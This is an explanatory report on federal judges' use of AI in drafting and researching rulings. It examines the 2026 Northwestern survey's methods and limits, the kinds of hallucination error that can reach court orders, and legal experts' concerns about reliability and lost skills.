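# Judges' Use of AI and the Reliability of Court Rulings: The Concerns Raised After the 2026 Northwestern Survey

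## How does a federal ruling get written, and where does AI come in?

Federal judges in the United States have begun to use artificial intelligence to research cases, prepare for hearings and sometimes draft rulings. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from Northwestern University and released on 30 March 2026, found that more than 60% of the 112 judges who responded had used an AI tool in their judicial work. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) covered the survey within a day. The Washington Post followed within a week with *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026), which included interviews with judges who use the tools and experts who distrust them. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University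 of Chicago, said that judges could not gamble with a technology that people do not fully understand and that sometimes makes things up.

A ruling is a judge's decision on a question in a case, usually in writing and with reasons. In American law those reasons rely heavily on earlier court decisions, which the judge cites by name, volume and page so that anyone can look them up. AI is a particular hazard in this kind of writing because it can invent plausible citations.

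The software in question is generative AI, which writes text by predicting likely words from patterns in its training data. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for judges by five judges and a professor, warns that generative AI does not work like an ordinary search engine and that its answers may be wrong. Some of these tools are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Companies such as Westlaw and Lexis build others for legal work and usually connect them to a database of real cases.

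Suppose a warehouse worker named Ruth Calder sues her employer, Bexley Storage, for firing her. Bexley asks the court to dismiss the suit because she filed it too late. Someone asks a chatbot for a decision that excuses late filing, and it produces *Marlow v. Tidewater Freight*, a 2009 appeals court decision, with a page number and a helpful quotation. No court ever decided such a case. The answer is a hallucination, which is false content that a generative AI tool presents as fact. It is also a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a court decision that does not exist or a quotation that the cited decision does not contain.

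One judge told Jaitley and colleagues about a law clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The tool cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

### The judges

The survey covered four kinds of federal judge and left out the Supreme Court. The duties and terms below come from U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges*, and the numbers are the survey team's count of judges in active service in August 2025.

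| Judge | Main work | Who appoints | Term | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | Bankruptcy cases only | Appeals judges of the region | 14 years, renewable | 319 |
| Magistrate | Warrants, early criminal hearings, pretrial motions, and civil trials if both sides consent | District judges of the court | 8 years, renewable | 612 |
| District | Civil and criminal trials, and the rulings that lead up to them | President, with Senate approval | Life (10 years in territorial courts) | 630 |
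| Appeals | Reviewing whether lower courts applied the law correctly, usually in panels of three | President, with Senate approval | Life | 177 |

A judge's office and staff are together called chambers. The staff usually includes one or more law clerks, who are lawyers, and sometimes interns, who are still law students. One judge who answered the survey, however, had no law clerk or other staff.

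### One motion, from filing to appeal

Bexley's request to end Calder's suit is called a motion. Its lawyers support the motion with a brief, a written argument full of citations, and Calder's lawyers file a brief in response. The papers go to the clerk of court, an administrator who keeps the court's records and is not one of the judge's law clerks. The clerk of court enters them on the docket, the official public list of filings and orders in a case, and sends them to the judge.

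Lawyers on either side may already have used AI to write their filings, and the first duty to check what they file is theirs. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) explained to the Senate that a lawyer who signs and files a paper affirms that existing law, or at least a non-frivolous argument, supports it, and that Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge punish one who falls short. The opposing lawyers provide a further check because they have a reason to look for errors.

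Research in chambers comes next. The *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) gives the fullest public account of how this should be done. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' education and research agency, published it two years before ChatGPT appeared. A law clerk reads the motion and both briefs and checks whether the lawyers' citations are accurate and relevant. The clerk then researches independently, in case both sides have missed a precedent that controls the outcome. The Center tells clerks to read the opinions in full and to check each useful case in Westlaw or Lexis to see whether later decisions have undercut it. The clerk then gives the judge a memo or a draft opinion.

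Legal research was the most common use of AI that judges reported, both for themselves and for their staff. They also use the tools to summarize documents and build timelines. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal district judge in Texas, told Wu that his law clerks would spend between half an hour and an hour on a chronology that an AI tool produces at once. In an age discrimination case with a lot of evidence, he said, he would upload everything and ask the tool to pick out statements that look discriminatory. Someone then has to go back to the documents, because a summary can contain errors and can leave things out without any sign that it has.

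In *Judging AI*, Rodriguez (2025) described testing AI on a voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He asked both an intern and Merlin, a document-search tool with generative AI built in, how curbside voting works in Texas. Merlin answered within seconds, with links to the testimony behind its statements. Rodriguez found the intern's summary more focused and better suited to pasting into an opinion, but he found Merlin's a good starting point for locating the evidence. The comparison was loose, because the intern worked from one witness on one day of trial while Merlin drew on several. Rodriguez is also an AI enthusiast who co-wrote both the survey and the 2025 guidelines. His account is good evidence of what a careful user does, but weaker evidence of what the typical judge does.

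Some motions then go to a hearing, where the lawyers argue in person. Judges have started using AI tools to suggest questions for the lawyers. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California, does this in technical cases and told the ABA Journal, in *How do judges use generative AI*, that some of the suggestions are junk but that they help Goddard think. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used a tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead* (2026). The risk here is less obvious than a fake case. As Dixon and colleagues pointed out, a judge may rely on information from an AI tool that neither side has had a chance to answer. At a hearing, the judge can at least read the information aloud and ask the lawyers about it.

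If the judge does not rule on the spot, someone has to draft an order. Often the law clerk does this, starting from the judge's earlier orders. The Federal Judicial Center warns that clerks who work this way commonly miss text that needs changing, so errors from borrowed text are older than AI. The judge may instead tell the winning side's lawyers to write a proposed order, a draft ruling for the judge to sign or edit. If those lawyers use AI, its text can enter the ruling from outside the court. The handbook's specific steps for reviewing such a draft are to confirm that it matches what the judge decided or the parties agreed to, and that the other side accepts its form. Checking citations is not one of those steps, but falls under a general rule to proofread everything the court issues.

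Judges' use of AI for drafting is changing quickly. When Rodriguez wrote about the voting case, he said he did not use generative AI to draft orders he would file. He had asked Merlin for draft findings only after publishing his own. Only two or three of the first draft's 12 pages were relevant, and it discussed parties the court had already dismissed. Merlin also applied the legal test the plaintiffs wanted. Rodriguez had chosen the same test, but he suspected that Merlin had picked it simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A much more detailed prompt, which only someone who knew the case could have written, produced 10 pages of findings that impressed him. By April 2026, he was telling Wu that he sometimes lets AI draft a ruling he will issue, in areas of law he knows well and after he has decided the outcome.

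The draft should then be cite-checked, ideally by a law clerk who did not write it. The checker confirms that each case supports the point it is cited for, and that the names, page numbers and quotations are right. The checker should also compare factual statements with the original transcripts and exhibits, because the Federal Judicial Center tells clerks not to trust the briefs for facts.

Some chambers also use AI to check citations. Goddard and her clerks use it to look for hallucinated cases before issuing an order. Rodriguez's chambers use a program called Clearbrief, which scores how well a cited source supports a sentence. Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, told the Administrative Office that even ordinary cite-checking products now include AI, and that his law clerks must verify the results. Without that verification, chambers are open to automation bias, the tendency to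 accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Last, the judge edits and signs the ruling. Judges differ widely in how much they write themselves, but they alone are responsible for the decision and the text. A 2026 guide by four judges and a professor says a judge must "personally own" every ruling issued in the judge's name, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge’s Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026). The signature is therefore the final check inside chambers, but it works only if the right document reaches the judge and then the docket. Neals and Wingate (2025), the latter a federal judge in Mississippi, both blamed their error-ridden 2025 rulings on early drafts that went onto the docket without the usual review.

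Once the order is on the docket, the clerk of court notifies the lawyers, and the losing side has good reason to read it closely. Its lawyers can ask the judge to fix a mistake, and the judge may withdraw the ruling. They may also be able to appeal. Three appeals judges will then usually consider whether the district judge applied the law correctly, and they can vacate the ruling, which cancels its legal effect. Appeals judges also draft rulings with the help of law clerks, so AI can be used at this stage too.

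Judges have less time for this process in an emergency. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that blocks an action until the court can hold a fuller hearing. (A preliminary injunction blocks the action for longer, while the case goes on.) A lawyer seeking a restraining order may ask the judge to sign it before the other side has heard of the request. Many of the ordinary checks on a ruling depend on time or on an opponent, and the judge may have little time and no opponent to hear from. Some judges therefore ordinarily refuse to sign until they have heard from both lawyers, if only by telephone.

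### Why an error in a ruling is different

If Calder's lawyer cites *Marlow* in a brief, Bexley's lawyers fail to find the case and tell the judge, who can ignore the argument and punish Calder's lawyer. This is embarrassing and wastes money, but nobody's rights have changed. If the judge cites *Marlow* in the order, Bexley has to keep defending a suit that the law may have barred, and it must obey the order until a court changes it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the committee, argued that life-tenured judges owe a higher standard of accuracy than lawyers because their rulings bind people.

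Rulings also matter beyond the case they decide. An appeals court's published opinion binds the district courts in its circuit, the region it covers, and later panels of the same court must normally follow it. A district judge's opinion does not bind other judges in this way, but lawyers cite such opinions and judges borrow their reasoning. Neals said he took his flawed opinion off the public docket partly so that no one would rely on it in future cases. A fake case is also more convincing after a judge has cited it. A researcher who finds *Marlow* in a federal court order has much less reason to be suspicious than one who finds it in a chatbot's answer.

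### Three kinds of error

"Hallucination" covers mistakes that are not all equally easy to catch. The crudest is a citation to a case that does not exist, like *Marlow*. Anyone who searches a legal database for the case can discover the error in a minute or so.

Misquotes and misdescriptions of real cases are harder to spot. Suppose the draft order in Calder's suit cites a real decision as excusing a late filing, when that decision enforced the deadline. The case name and page number are correct, so a quick search turns up nothing wrong, and the checker has to read the opinion. If the draft also quotes words that the opinion does not contain, the citation is fabricated even though the case is real. An inaccurate paraphrase also misstates the case but is not a fabrication. Jaitley and colleagues noted that legal AI tools with access to real cases can reduce the risk of fake ones, but that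 mistakes in summarizing what a court held are harder to eliminate.

The remaining kind of error is a false statement about the facts of the dispute. The draft might say that Bexley fired Calder in March when every document puts it in May, or quote a supervisor who never gave evidence. Searching a legal database won't catch this, because the correct facts are in the case file. The parties are best placed to notice, but they usually see the ruling only once it is in force. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the flawed orders of 2025 also had such errors, referring to people who did not appear in the case and attributing invented quotes to defendants.

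## How many federal judges use AI, and how firm is the figure?

How often errors like these can reach a ruling depends partly on how many judges and law clerks use AI. The best evidence on federal judges is the survey by Jaitley and colleagues. Daniel Linna, the Northwestern law professor who led it with the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian, said in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that the team knew of no earlier survey of a random sample of federal judges about AI. The headline figure of more than 60% using AI is roughly right for the 112 judges who answered, but much less certain for federal judges as a whole, mainly because 390 of the judges who received the survey did not answer.

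### How the researchers chose the judges

No definitive list of federal judges exists, so the team compiled one from directories and court websites. The list had 1,738 active judges and left out those on senior status, who are semi-retired but may still hear cases.

The team drew a stratified random sample of 502 judges from this list. They split the judges into bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, gave every judge a random number, and took about 29% of each group, starting from the highest number. Sampling each group at about the same rate keeps its share of the sample close to its share of the list. The random numbers keep researchers from favoring judges they know or expect to be interested.

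The judges received an e-mail on 1 December 2025 saying that a survey of about five minutes was coming. The survey went out on 2 December and closed on 19 December, after three reminders. The 112 responses were 22.3% of the sample. Four of them were just e-mails from judges saying they did not use AI in their work, and the researchers counted these judges as non-users.

| Judge | Contacted | Answered | Response rate | Used a listed AI tool | Used one weekly or daily |
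|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 33.7% | 20 | 10 |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 18.1% | 20 | 7 |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23.6% | 23 | 6 |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 | 11.8% | 6 | 2 |
| All | 502 | 112 | 22.3% | 69 | 25 |

Jaitley and colleagues report AI use as percentages. The last two columns give the corresponding numbers of judges, with the appeals row calculated by subtraction. All six appeals judges who answered had used an AI tool, but six is far too few to represent 177, and Jaitley and colleagues treat their answers as anecdotal. Without them, 63 of 106 judges (59.4%) had used a tool, so the "more than 60%" figure depends on including the group that the survey covers worst.

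The version of the paper released ahead of journal publication also swaps two response rates in its discussion of limitations. It gives 23.6% for magistrate judges and 18.1% for district judges, but 32 of 177 magistrate judges responded (18.1%), as did 43 of 182 district judges (23.6%). The counts are correct throughout, so the error doesn't change any results.

Rodriguez, the Texas judge who uses AI in his own chambers, is one of the paper's five authors. He also helped found the Judicial AI Consortium, a group of judges that teaches other judges about the technology, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). He therefore has a stake in how people see judges' use of AI. However, only the Northwestern researchers could see the raw responses; he received totals and answers with the identifying details removed. The survey's welcome page named Linna, Subrahmanian and the New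 York City Bar Association, but not him. His involvement is a reason to read the paper's recommendations with some care, particularly its call for more training, but it casts little doubt on the counts.

### What the judges reported

In the first question, judges reported how often they used each of 12 listed products at work: daily, weekly, monthly, rarely or never. The researchers then classified each judge by the tool that judge used most often. By this measure, 61.6% had used at least one and 38.4% had used none. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that 5.4% of all respondents used AI daily, 17% weekly, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely.

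Of the judges who answered, 22.4% used AI weekly or daily. The headline figure of 61.6% covers 69 judges, 44 of whom used AI monthly or less often. It would include a judge who had tried ChatGPT a couple of times as well as one who opened Westlaw's AI every morning.

Westlaw's AI research tools were the most common, at 38.4%, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6%. CoCounsel, another legal AI tool from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, was at about 21%, and Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were at about 15% each. Fifteen judges used Westlaw's AI weekly or daily, while five used ChatGPT weekly and none used it daily. Nobody reported using Harvey or Legora, two AI products built for lawyers.

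Another question was about what the judges used AI for, and 110 answered it. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. No other task on the list reached 10%. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% used it to edit them. Drafting letters, e-mails and articles was more common, at 7.3%.

A further 4.5% said they used AI to "inform decisions" and 1.8% to "make decisions". The 1.8% represents only two judges. The survey did not define "make decisions", and the paper does not report what those judges meant by it. They may have let a tool settle a legal question, or they may have meant something much more trivial. Two answers are also too few for a reliable estimate. Even if the 110 judges who answered this question were a random sample of the 1,738, the total number who use AI this way could plausibly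 be anywhere from a handful to more than 100. The same uncertainty applies to the two who draft filed documents with AI.

Bankruptcy judges used AI most often, with 32.2% using it weekly or daily, compared with 21.9% of magistrate judges and 13.9% of district judges. The margins of error for these groups are 14 to 17 points in either direction, so some or all of the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, it is mildly reassuring about the most far-reaching rulings, because district judges have the broadest trial powers of the three. District judges were also the most likely to have never used a listed tool, at 46.5%.

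Judges who use AI outside work tend to use it at work as well. Outside work, 38% used it daily or weekly, for things like planning trips or looking up household repairs. Jaitley and colleagues tested the link with a chi-square test and got a p-value of about 0.000004, meaning that so strong a pattern would almost never arise by chance if the two habits were unrelated. The p-value is only approximate, because the 108 judges were spread over 25 combinations of answers, some of them almost empty. The researchers call the link moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.355 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

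The respondents split almost evenly on AI's prospects in the judiciary, with 47 optimistic, 45 concerned and 16 neutral. Magistrate judges leaned toward optimism, by 46.7% to 30%, while bankruptcy and district judges leaned toward concern. Many of the concerned judges wrote about invented cases or the loss of legal skills. Optimism was often conditional, and several optimistic judges said AI would be useful as long as someone checked its output.

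### Rules and training in chambers

The survey also asked judges whether they let their staff use AI. Of the 108 who answered, 7.4% permitted and encouraged it, 25.9% permitted it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban and 20.4% formally prohibited it. Another 24.1% had no official policy, and the remaining few had no chambers staff. Formal bans were much rarer among bankruptcy judges (6.7%) than among magistrate and district judges (about 26% each).

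These labels are an imprecise guide to what judges allow. One judge who "permitted and encouraged" AI had a firm rule against letting it generate the text of orders or opinions. Another had "formally prohibited" AI but let law clerks use Westlaw's version for legal research. The two chambers may be quite similar in practice. A judge with no official policy barred staff from using AI for court documents or legal analysis, while another in the same category did not care where an argument came from as long as it was correct. Jaitley and colleagues concede that the option "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was ambiguous, because some judges who chose it then described uses they allowed.

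The written comments are more useful than the percentages. Judges in every category distinguished research from drafting, and many allowed AI for research only if someone verified the results. Some let their clerks use only the AI built into Westlaw or Lexis. One judge wrote that citing hallucinated cases was a firing offense. Another let clerks help test CoCounsel, then imposed a ban after the whole chambers agreed that the risks outweighed the benefits for case research and decisions. The comments don't show how well staff follow these rules.

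Only 31 judges, or 29% of those who answered, had attended AI training provided by their court administration. While 45.5% said the administration had not provided any, 15.7% were not sure and 38.9% remembered an offer. About three quarters of those who remembered an offer attended. Among district judges, 16.7% had attended training, compared with 40.0% of magistrate judges.

Jaitley and colleagues see an unmet demand for training. The high attendance partly supports this, but courts may have offered training first where judges were asking for it, and judges who answer a survey about AI may be more eager than others to attend a class on it. The judges' comments are better evidence, because several asked for training outright, including one who had banned AI on pain of dismissal but was willing to reconsider if the team learned to use it properly.

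### The judges who changed their answer

On the question about tasks, 56 of the 110 judges (51%) chose "I don't use AI in my work", while 38.4% had said they never used any of the listed tools. The difference comes from 15 judges who chose this answer after reporting that they used at least one tool (seven rarely, five monthly and three weekly).

Jaitley and colleagues suggest that these judges may have overlooked something, or that they use AI so little that they did not count it. Infrequent use is a plausible explanation for the seven who use it rarely, but a weak one for the three who use it every week. The wording may also have mattered, since the survey deliberately left AI undefined. A judge who recognizes "Westlaw AI-Assisted Research" on a list may think of it as Westlaw when a later question asks about AI.

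Other judges may have answered the first question by counting uses that had little to do with judging and posed no risk to anyone's case. When asked to describe other uses, some mentioned speeches, slides and an outline for a legal education course. One used ChatGPT to understand the technology and added that it played no part in the judge's work. Another, preparing for a talk by a foreign jurist, asked Copilot for historical sources on the speaker's country.

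If the fifteen do not count as users, 54 of 112 remain, or 48%. The survey therefore supports either a clear majority or slightly less than half. The higher figure is probably the better estimate of how many respondents had ever used one of these tools in a work setting, because a list of product names helps people remember. But it is a generous count of judges who use AI in their work, as most readers would understand that phrase, and it provides very little information about AI in rulings.

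Press coverage tended to omit these distinctions. Bloomberg Law reported that over 60% "of federal judges" had used an AI tool, though it also gave the number of responses and the lower figure for weekly use. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* more accurately applied the percentage only to the judges who responded.

### The 390 judges who did not answer

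Jaitley and colleagues report a margin of error of 9 points at a 95% confidence level. Suppose that exactly half of the 1,738 judges used AI. If researchers repeatedly drew 112 judges at random and every one of them answered, about 95 of every 100 draws would produce a figure between 41% and 59%. The usual formula for this margin is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of users and n is the number of judges who answer. With p at 0.5 and n at 112 it gives 9.3 points. A standard correction for having reached a noticeable part of a small population reduces that to 9.0. For the actual result of 61.6% the margin is slightly smaller, about 8.7 points, which gives a range from 53% to 70%.

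That range accounts only for chance differences between random samples. The 502 judges were chosen at random, but the 112 who replied decided for themselves whether to answer. If judges who use AI were more or less willing to reply than other judges, the survey could be off by much more than 9 points.

The share of the 502 judges who use AI could range from 13.7% (69 judges), if none of the 390 who did not respond use it, to 91.4% (459 judges), if all of them do. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the responses are consistent with any figure between them.

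If the judges who did not answer used AI at half the rate of those who did, the figure for the whole sample would be about 38%. For a majority of the 502 to be users, at least 183 of the 390 who did not answer, or 47%, would have to be users. That is quite possible, but anyone who says that most federal judges have used AI for their work is assuming it.

There is no good way to tell whether response bias made the 61.6% figure too high or too low. The paper notes that judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, or that judges who use AI may not have responded because they did not want to reveal it. Both are plausible. The four judges who e-mailed to say they did not use AI, without answering the survey, suggest that other non-users may have neither responded nor e-mailed. If so, the figure is too high.

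Judges who had used AI, such as ChatGPT to draft an order, might well have preferred not to respond, too. The survey promised confidentiality but required an e-mail address, and it arrived five months after the two error-ridden federal rulings of July 2025 came to light. The same reluctance could affect the answers of judges who did respond, especially on drafting and decision-making.

The four groups' unequal response rates barely affect the result. Bankruptcy judges answered more often than magistrate judges, so they are overrepresented in the total, but weighting each group by its share of the 1,738 judges raises the figure only from 61.6% to about 63%. Reweighting cannot correct for differences within a group between the judges who answered and those who did not.

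A survey run by the judiciary itself can get a much higher response rate. The UK Judiciary's *Judicial Attitude Survey 2024* (2025) got responses from 94% of salaried judges, although only 55% of the judges and tribunal members paid by the day or session took part. It was a general survey of working life, not a count of AI users, but a similar effort by the US courts would remove most of the doubt about the Northwestern figure.

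### What judges may not know about their clerks

The survey went only to judges, so its information about law clerks and other staff is secondhand. Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves. For legal research, 39.8% said their staff used AI, about 10 points more than said they used it themselves. 45% said that nobody else in their chambers used AI.

Actual use is probably higher than reported. As Jaitley and colleagues argue, chambers worked without AI until recently, so a judge who hears nothing about it will tend to assume that nothing has changed. The opposite mistake, believing that clerks use AI when they do not, seems less likely. Clerks whose chambers ban AI also have a reason to keep quiet about using it.

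The design of the question may have made this worse. Judges had to give an answer, and "I don't know" was not an option. One judge picked "other" and wrote that they didn't know, and another was not certain whether the staff used any type of AI. A judge who was equally unsure but more hurried could easily have ticked the box for no use. Some of the 45% may therefore have reported no use only because they had not heard of any.

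For anyone worried about rulings, the most serious gap in the survey is that the 1.8% who draft filed documents with AI are judges describing only their own habits. Clerks often write the first draft, so AI text can enter an opinion whose judge has never used a chatbot. One respondent wrote that law clerks were the main users of AI tools. The 1.8% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of rulings, or of chambers, in which AI has done some of the writing.

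### Other surveys of judges

As of December 2026, the Northwestern survey appears to be the most recent random sample of federal judges. Axios was still using its numbers in July 2026, and Linna and Subrahmanian plan to continue and expand the study. Other surveys cover different people or use different questions, so they cannot confirm or refute the 61.6% figure.

In the study closest in time to the survey, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges in ten states in October and November 2025, according to *Judicial use of generative AI* from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that supports state court systems. All 13 used generative AI in their work, but Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* notes that they were identified as early adopters. Their answers help explain how such judges use the tools but cannot show how common such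 use is among judges. Amy Cyphert, a law professor and co-author of the resulting paper, said in West Virginia University's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) that the project began because so little data existed on judges' own use.

A survey of state courts, where most American judges work, produced a far lower figure. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) is a survey of judges and court staff by the research arm of the company that sells Westlaw and CoCounsel. Of the 443 people who responded in March and April 2025, 17% said their court was using generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). The question was about the court, so a judge who used ChatGPT privately in a court that had adopted nothing could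 truthfully have said no. The survey also took place about eight months before Northwestern's and combined judges' answers with those of other staff. The difference between 17% and 61.6% is therefore weak evidence that federal judges use AI more than state judges do.

An attempt to survey judges in San Diego County shows how hard this information is to get. Yvonne Campos, a judge there, said in Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that only 10% to 12% of 135 judges responded, about 15 people, and that most were unwilling to discuss AI use. Several who had tried the tools stopped using them after getting inaccurate information. Northwestern's response rate of 22.3% is higher, but the San Diego attempt shows that the subject itself can make judges reluctant to respond.

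Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, surveyed judges and court staff about generative AI in 2024. About half had some experience with it, according to Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros* (2026). Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2 December 2026) reported from newer CNJ data that judges' use had risen sharply, and that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclosed it. Brazilian courts have a different legal system and an enormous caseload, so the level of use there is a poor guide to use in the United States. The rise is more relevant, because the Northwestern answers are now a year old and American judges' use may also have grown since.

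AI use among American judges has probably grown as well. In December 2025, several judges said they had no approved AI tools or were waiting for their court to provide them. One wrote that the district was not yet in a pilot program, and that everyone in chambers would start using the tools once they had access and training.

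## What worried legal experts in April 2026, and what was the reply?

The survey caused little alarm at first. Bloomberg Law quoted no outside critic when it covered the survey on 31 March 2026. The warning from "experts" came a day or two later, in Wu's article for the Washington Post. The article had appeared by 2 April, when Althouse (2026), a retired law professor and blogger, quoted its headline. Minnesota Lawyer reprinted the article on 6 April.

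Wu wrote that "some experts" worried that AI's unreliability could compromise judges' authority. The only critic Wu named was Eric Posner, though Wu may have spoken to others. Posner's remark, that judges cannot gamble with a technology that hallucinates, was not about authority. The other people quoted were three judges who use AI and Michael Navin, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, who spoke about how common such use is.

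The caveats soon disappeared. On 3 April, Torre News' *US federal judges increasingly turn to AI* (2026) replaced "some experts worry" with "experts warn". It also gave Posner's quotation in different words, and ended with a further warning from unnamed experts about using AI for life-and-death decisions. But several other people made more detailed arguments that month, which are worth taking seriously however many experts Wu had in mind.

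### Can judges rely on a tool that invents things?

Posner's argument, as quoted, is missing a premise. Rulings matter a great deal and generative AI makes things up, but the conclusion that judges should avoid it follows only if they and their staff cannot be trusted to catch the fabrications.

Three judges Wu interviewed said they do not rely on AI to decide how to rule. Rodriguez said he does his own preparation and treats AI as "an extra set of eyes". He may ask it for chronologies, questions for the lawyers and weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles County judge, is testing Learned Hand, an AI tool built for judges, and asks it which California authorities control a question. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida state circuit court, said a judge can take an AI draft and add facts, case law and findings, and that this is always quicker than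 starting from scratch. Most of the tools link to the laws and cases they cite, so a judge can look them up.

In one of Patterson's examples, the AI tool comes closer to deciding a case than he suggested. His court uses it to analyze the law in the parties' pleadings and report whether good law supports a claim. A judge can check that answer, but it is already a legal conclusion. The court is testing its tools on old cases and on active ones in which litigants are still waiting for a ruling.

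The best support for the premise missing from Posner's argument came from a judge who answered the survey by Jaitley and colleagues. The judge would not be worried if all judges and clerks were careful, but said that those who write badly, research badly or want the easy way out will be tempted to skip the checks. The judge had carried between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, and admitted to being unlikely to notice fake cases cited in lawyers' briefs unless the other side pointed them out. Rodriguez's good habits do little to answer this worry, which is about judges and clerks who don't share them.

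Scott Greenfield, a criminal defense lawyer, thought Posner was only partly right. In a 6 April post on the blog Simple Justice, *What Role Should AI Play In Judging?*, he wrote that judges can and do gamble with technology they don't fully understand. They also made mistakes before AI, which is why appeals courts exist.

### Posner's own experiments

Posner has tested language models as judges, though not for hallucination. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

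GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students had behaved the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to make the model more like a judge, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but the model would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

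University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner described a further experiment in a lecture on 16 April. Human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

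Neither experiment measured how often a model invents a case, so they don't support the remark in the Post. If anything, the second counts against it, at least for well-defined legal questions. In the lecture, Posner objected to AI judges for different reasons. He thinks good judging involves more than applying rules, and that a model trained on published opinions learns only the official version of how judges decide. He also said that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

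He is not against using AI to write, either. In their blog post *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) published a summary of the war crimes experiment, disclosing at the top that Claude had written it and they had lightly edited it. Where Claude suggested that AI might suit cases that call for strict application of rules, they added in brackets that they doubted many such cases existed. This is roughly how Patterson says a judge should treat an AI draft, though much less depends on a blog post than on a ruling.

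### The errors nobody notices

Greenfield was more worried about mistakes that are harder to find than fake citations. If a judge uses AI to summarize the papers or find weaknesses in an argument, the AI may make small errors that can decide a case. Lawyers sometimes labor over every word of a brief, and a bland summary may lose the distinction they were trying to make without the judge ever knowing it was there. The tool will still seem to work well, so judges' favorable reports are weak evidence that it does.

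Suppose Ruth Calder states in her brief that Bexley fired her in May but sent the letter to an old address, so she didn't learn of it until June. The deadline for her suit may depend on which date counts. An AI summary includes only the May firing. The judge relies on this accurate but incomplete summary and dismisses the case as too late.

Calder's lawyer would notice if the ruling ignored the June date, and could challenge it. But to an outsider, it would look as if the judge had considered the argument and rejected it with little explanation, and someone who has lost her job may not be able to afford an appeal. Greenfield offered no evidence of how often this happens, and such evidence would be difficult to collect because the errors he describes leave no obvious mark.

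Two survey comments give the worry some support. One judge had heard from a colleague that AI, asked to summarize a transcript, made up a witness. The account is secondhand, and somebody evidently caught the error. Another judge already worried about glossing over a nuance when editing employees' work and thought AI multiplied the risk.

Althouse also argued that judges who feel they know where the right answer lies may have got that feeling from something in the supposedly neutral timeline they read to get up to speed. A commenter on her post pointed to Rodriguez's request for statements that look discriminatory. The commenter wrote that this wording is likely to produce such statements, and that a different wording might produce the opposite result.

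In his 2025 article, Rodriguez warned that a judge may become "anchored" to an AI answer, or accept it because it fits what the judge already believes, though he added that the second can happen without AI. He also recommended tools that link each statement to the evidence. These links are much less useful for finding what a summary omits than for checking what it contains.

The timing of a judge's AI use probably matters, because a judge who has already read the papers and reached a view is harder to influence. Rodriguez suggested using AI to question a draft after someone has written it, and he lets AI draft only after he has decided. But he told Wu that he usually begins preparing for a hearing with an AI-generated chronology, and Althouse's worry applies most at that stage.

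### Will judges and clerks lose the skill?

Several judges in the survey worried less about AI's errors than about its effect on the people who use it. One had a spouse who teaches and had seen the effect on students' thinking and writing. This judge pointed out that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030. Another thought that using AI for research and analysis could be the start of "atrophying judicial skills". A third wrote that lawyers and judges learn to depend on AI, and that judges and clerks need to do research and analysis regularly to keep thinking critically.

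If they are right, the damage would extend to the checks that the other judges rely on. A clerk who has rarely had to work out what a case decided will be worse at spotting an AI summary that gets it wrong. The same concern applies to Rodriguez's remark that his clerks would be "wasting" up to an hour on a chronology. Greenfield called that description dubious because the time goes into getting the chronology right. The hour may also help train a new clerk.

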